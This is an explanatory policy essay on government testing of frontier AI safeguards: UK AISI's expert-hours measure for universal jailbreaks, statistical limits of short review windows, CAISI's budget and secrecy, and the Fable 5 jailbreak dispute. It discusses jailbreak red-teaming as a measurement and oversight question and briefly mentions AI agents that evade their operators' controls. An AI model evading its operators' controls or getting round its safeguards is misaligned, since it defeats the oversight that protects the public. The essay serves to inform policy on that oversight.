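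CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the head of NIST was its acting director. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The center was still producing guidance, and in October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling AI agents that evade their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards.

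The order includes a 30-day review, but the rules for it have not been published. Outsiders therefore cannot look up whether a particular model went through the review or what would have made it fail.

### Counting the hours an expert needs

UK AISI's best-known measure of a safeguard is the working time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Davies reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, a 42-fold increase. The measure is a better guide to an attacker's effort than a block rate is, because it reflects the work of inventing the attack and not just the odds that a given prompt works.

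The average time to find a universal jailbreak depends heavily on how testers treat failed attempts. Suppose three testers find one after 3, 5 and 8 hours, and a fourth gives up after 40. The three who succeeded took about 5 hours on average, but the four together spent 56 hours on three discoveries, or nearly 19 hours per discovery. A tester's skill and inside information matter just as much, and someone who broke the previous version may need only a small change to break the next. A longer average time for a newer model is good evidence of stronger safeguards only if similar people with similar access tested both models.

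UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, often within hours. In response, OpenAI worked on individual attacks before release but did not block the whole class. The result was useful but fairly modest for a test with so much access.

Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak by June 12. The company doesn't say how many of those hours were the government's or what access each group had, so Fable 5's safeguards can't be directly compared with OpenAI's.

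Even if testing on that scale finds no universal jailbreak, the public may find one after release because its combined effort is greater than the testers'. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours without a success, and that successes come at a steady rate. By the rule of three, the average time to find a universal jailbreak is then at least about 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. If 1,000 equally skilled outsiders each spend ten hours on the model in its first month, they put in 10,000 hours and could find about ten. The real number would probably be lower, because most outsiders are less skilled than UK AISI's staff and risk being banned.

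CAISI's own findings on safeguards are harder to find. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Trump's latest AI order into effect. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The pause may explain why CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards reached the public only through Anthropic.

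### A month with five testers

The table shows what five full-time testers could learn about safeguards in each of the three windows considered for the order, if they worked on nothing else. It again assumes that discoveries come at a steady rate. The last column is based on Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, in which red-teamers found one high-risk flaw in about 1,736 hours.

| Window | Hours of testing | Average time to a universal jailbreak, if they find none (95% confidence) | Chance of finding a flaw as rare as the one in Anthropic's classifiers |
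|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 400 | at least 134 hours | 21% |
| 30 days | 840 | at least 280 hours | 38% |
| 90 days | 2,560 | at least 854 hours | 77% |

Even two weeks is plenty of time to test a system that an expert can break in seven hours. The short window is a problem for the best-defended models, which are also likely to be the most capable. Over 30 days, five testers would more likely than not miss a flaw as rare as the one this estimate is based on. The estimate is rough because it relies on that single discovery.

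Real testers also have to split their month between capabilities and safeguards, and between cyber and biology. Agents take even longer to test because someone has to read the steps they took. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told AP that checking the final result isn't enough, because an agent can seem to finish a task correctly after making a huge mistake on the way.

CAISI has $10 million a year for all its work, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At an assumed annual cost of $300,000 per person, that would pay for 33 people, with almost nothing left for computing. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that search would cost more than $1.4 million, about a seventh of CAISI's annual budget.

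Anthropic's offer of staff and compute would help with that, and a body this small should probably accept it. Accepting would make the body somewhat dependent on the company whose product it is testing. A developer that supplies the machines, engineers and access can slow a test down without refusing it.

### Saying in advance what the safeguards must do

Testers can't determine whether a model passed, however many hours they spend, unless someone has defined a pass. Under UK AISI's published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, a developer should first state what its safeguards have to achieve. It should then describe the safeguards it will use, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why the evidence and the plan justify going ahead.

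The order of these steps matters because a developer can fail only if it sets a requirement before testing, such as "no universal cyber jailbreak within 1,000 expert hours, by testers who can see the classifiers' labels". The later steps also make assessment recurring, because the developer has to say before launch what would make it test again. However, the principles don't specify the requirement itself, so a company could follow all of them and still choose a target that is too easy.

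The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents, among other things, as Hürriyet Daily News notes. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Companies can opt out of the American framework but not the European duties. However, the developer is mainly responsible for the testing, and can release a model without waiting for a government's verdict.

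New York and California have also passed laws on frontier models. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. For now, neither state replaces a federal tester with access to the unreleased model.

### Why have a government do it?

Government testers can draw on classified information that private red-teamers lack, although private red-teamers can attack a model just as well and sometimes better. To judge what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, a tester has to know what attackers can already do, and intelligence agencies know more about that than anyone who relies on published tools. For example, they may know that a foreign intelligence service already has an exploit that a company considers new. In biology, specialists with security clearances can examine answers that a company's own graders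 shouldn't be circulating.

Government testers also have no product to sell and no bounties to pay. AP points out that AI companies can limit the access of the private testing firms they hire, or stop using them. This is a fair argument for a public tester with legal powers, but a weaker one for CAISI, because companies give it access voluntarily and could limit that too.

Government testers who are independent of the companies can also face political pressure. According to Tom's Hardware's report on the May agreements, Collin Burns lost the job of CAISI director after four days, and White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. Burns had given up Anthropic equity to take the position. Critics told AP they feared that the new reporting line would let the White House alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought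 that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, and if a report isn't published, the public can't tell whether anyone softened it.

AP contrasts this with car safety, where the government crashes vehicles into walls and publishes the data. CAISI could publish similar data without helping attackers. It could list the model and date, the safeguards tested, the access testers had and the hours they spent, the number of jailbreaks by severity, and how many still worked at launch. It could keep the prompts and harmful answers secret.

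The public would gain most from comparisons between companies. CAISI has access to models from all five major developers, so it could test each with the same attacks for the same number of hours and avoid many of the problems that prevent published scores from being compared. But it would have to insist on equal access. If one company shows testers its classifiers' labels and another offers only a customer account, the first will probably look worse because it gave testers more access.

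### Secret questions and secret rules

Government tests need some secrecy. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that no model has seen. In July, NIST started its own testbed, which uses data kept out of circulation, according to ExecutiveGov. Publishing a classified benchmark might also reveal which attacks the NSA worries about.

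This reasoning applies to the test questions, but the administration has also withheld the rules for taking part. In a post, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public won't learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or who the trusted partners are. Semafor noted that companies that missed the August briefing had to decide whether to opt in without knowing what they were opting into. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) say the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

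The administration could publish the timetable, the confidentiality conditions, the appeal route and the partners' names while keeping every test item classified. None of these facts would help anyone cheat on the benchmark. The administration hasn't explained why it withholds them, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

### Voluntary, up to a point

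The order expressly bars using its framework to create a mandatory licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls the framework voluntary in form but stresses how much machinery it sets up. An article in The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview in practice amount to a gate that companies can't publicly challenge.

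The events of June support this reading. The clause against licensing limits only that section of the order. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic. A company deciding whether to submit its next model has to take that power into account. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that giving officials a say over trusted partners could lead to the scheme being used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk.

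By contrast, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told reporters in June that voluntary frameworks aren't enough and that the government needs the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

These complaints can both be true, because an unwritten licence puts heavy pressure on a company that depends on official goodwill but very little on one that doesn't, such as a foreign developer that posts its model's parameters online. A statute could fix both problems by giving officials a clear power to block releases and companies a clear test to pass. Anthropic asked for something like this on June 30, when it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

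### When the safeguards change the next day

A government test applies only to the version tested. Anthropic has revised Fable's biology and cyber safeguards since June, so whatever CAISI concluded about them that month describes a system that customers no longer use.

Repeating a 30-day review after each update would do harm by delaying urgent repairs. It would be better to match the review to the type of change. A developer could release a stricter classifier at once and tell the testers afterwards. Before loosening a rule, moving to a new base model or switching off a layer for some customers, it could rerun the attacks that the testers left with it and, if the results are worse, give the testers a few days with the new version. The May agreements already allow assessments after release, and Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards built in response to jailbreaks. Neither clearly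 covers a classifier that the company relaxes because users complained.

### Would a pass have prevented the Fable 5 dispute?

Fable 5 had more or less passed its pre-launch tests, which found no universal jailbreak, but the Commerce Department still issued its order three days after the launch.

The two results were consistent, because the testers had been looking for universal jailbreaks and the Amazon researchers reported what Anthropic considered a narrow one. A model can pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still have hundreds of undiscovered narrow ones. A pass can protect a company from a sudden recall only if the government says beforehand which later findings would cancel it.

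Anthropic launched Fable 5 before the government had set up the process that some officials complained it should have waited for. At launch, the order was a week old, the clearinghouse wasn't due for another three weeks, and the framework wasn't due until August.

A standing arrangement with testers could have helped more than the pass itself. With access to both the protected Fable 5 and the unrestricted Mythos 5, CAISI's staff could have tried Amazon's technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. This test might have taken a few days and would have addressed the point on which the two sides disagreed. CAISI tested the safeguards before the controls ended, but neither it nor Anthropic has said whether those tests included this one.

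That would have required officials to wait for the result, or at least to restrict the model for a few days instead of nearly three weeks. Some officials might have done neither, because they also objected to Anthropic's attitude, which CAISI doesn't test.
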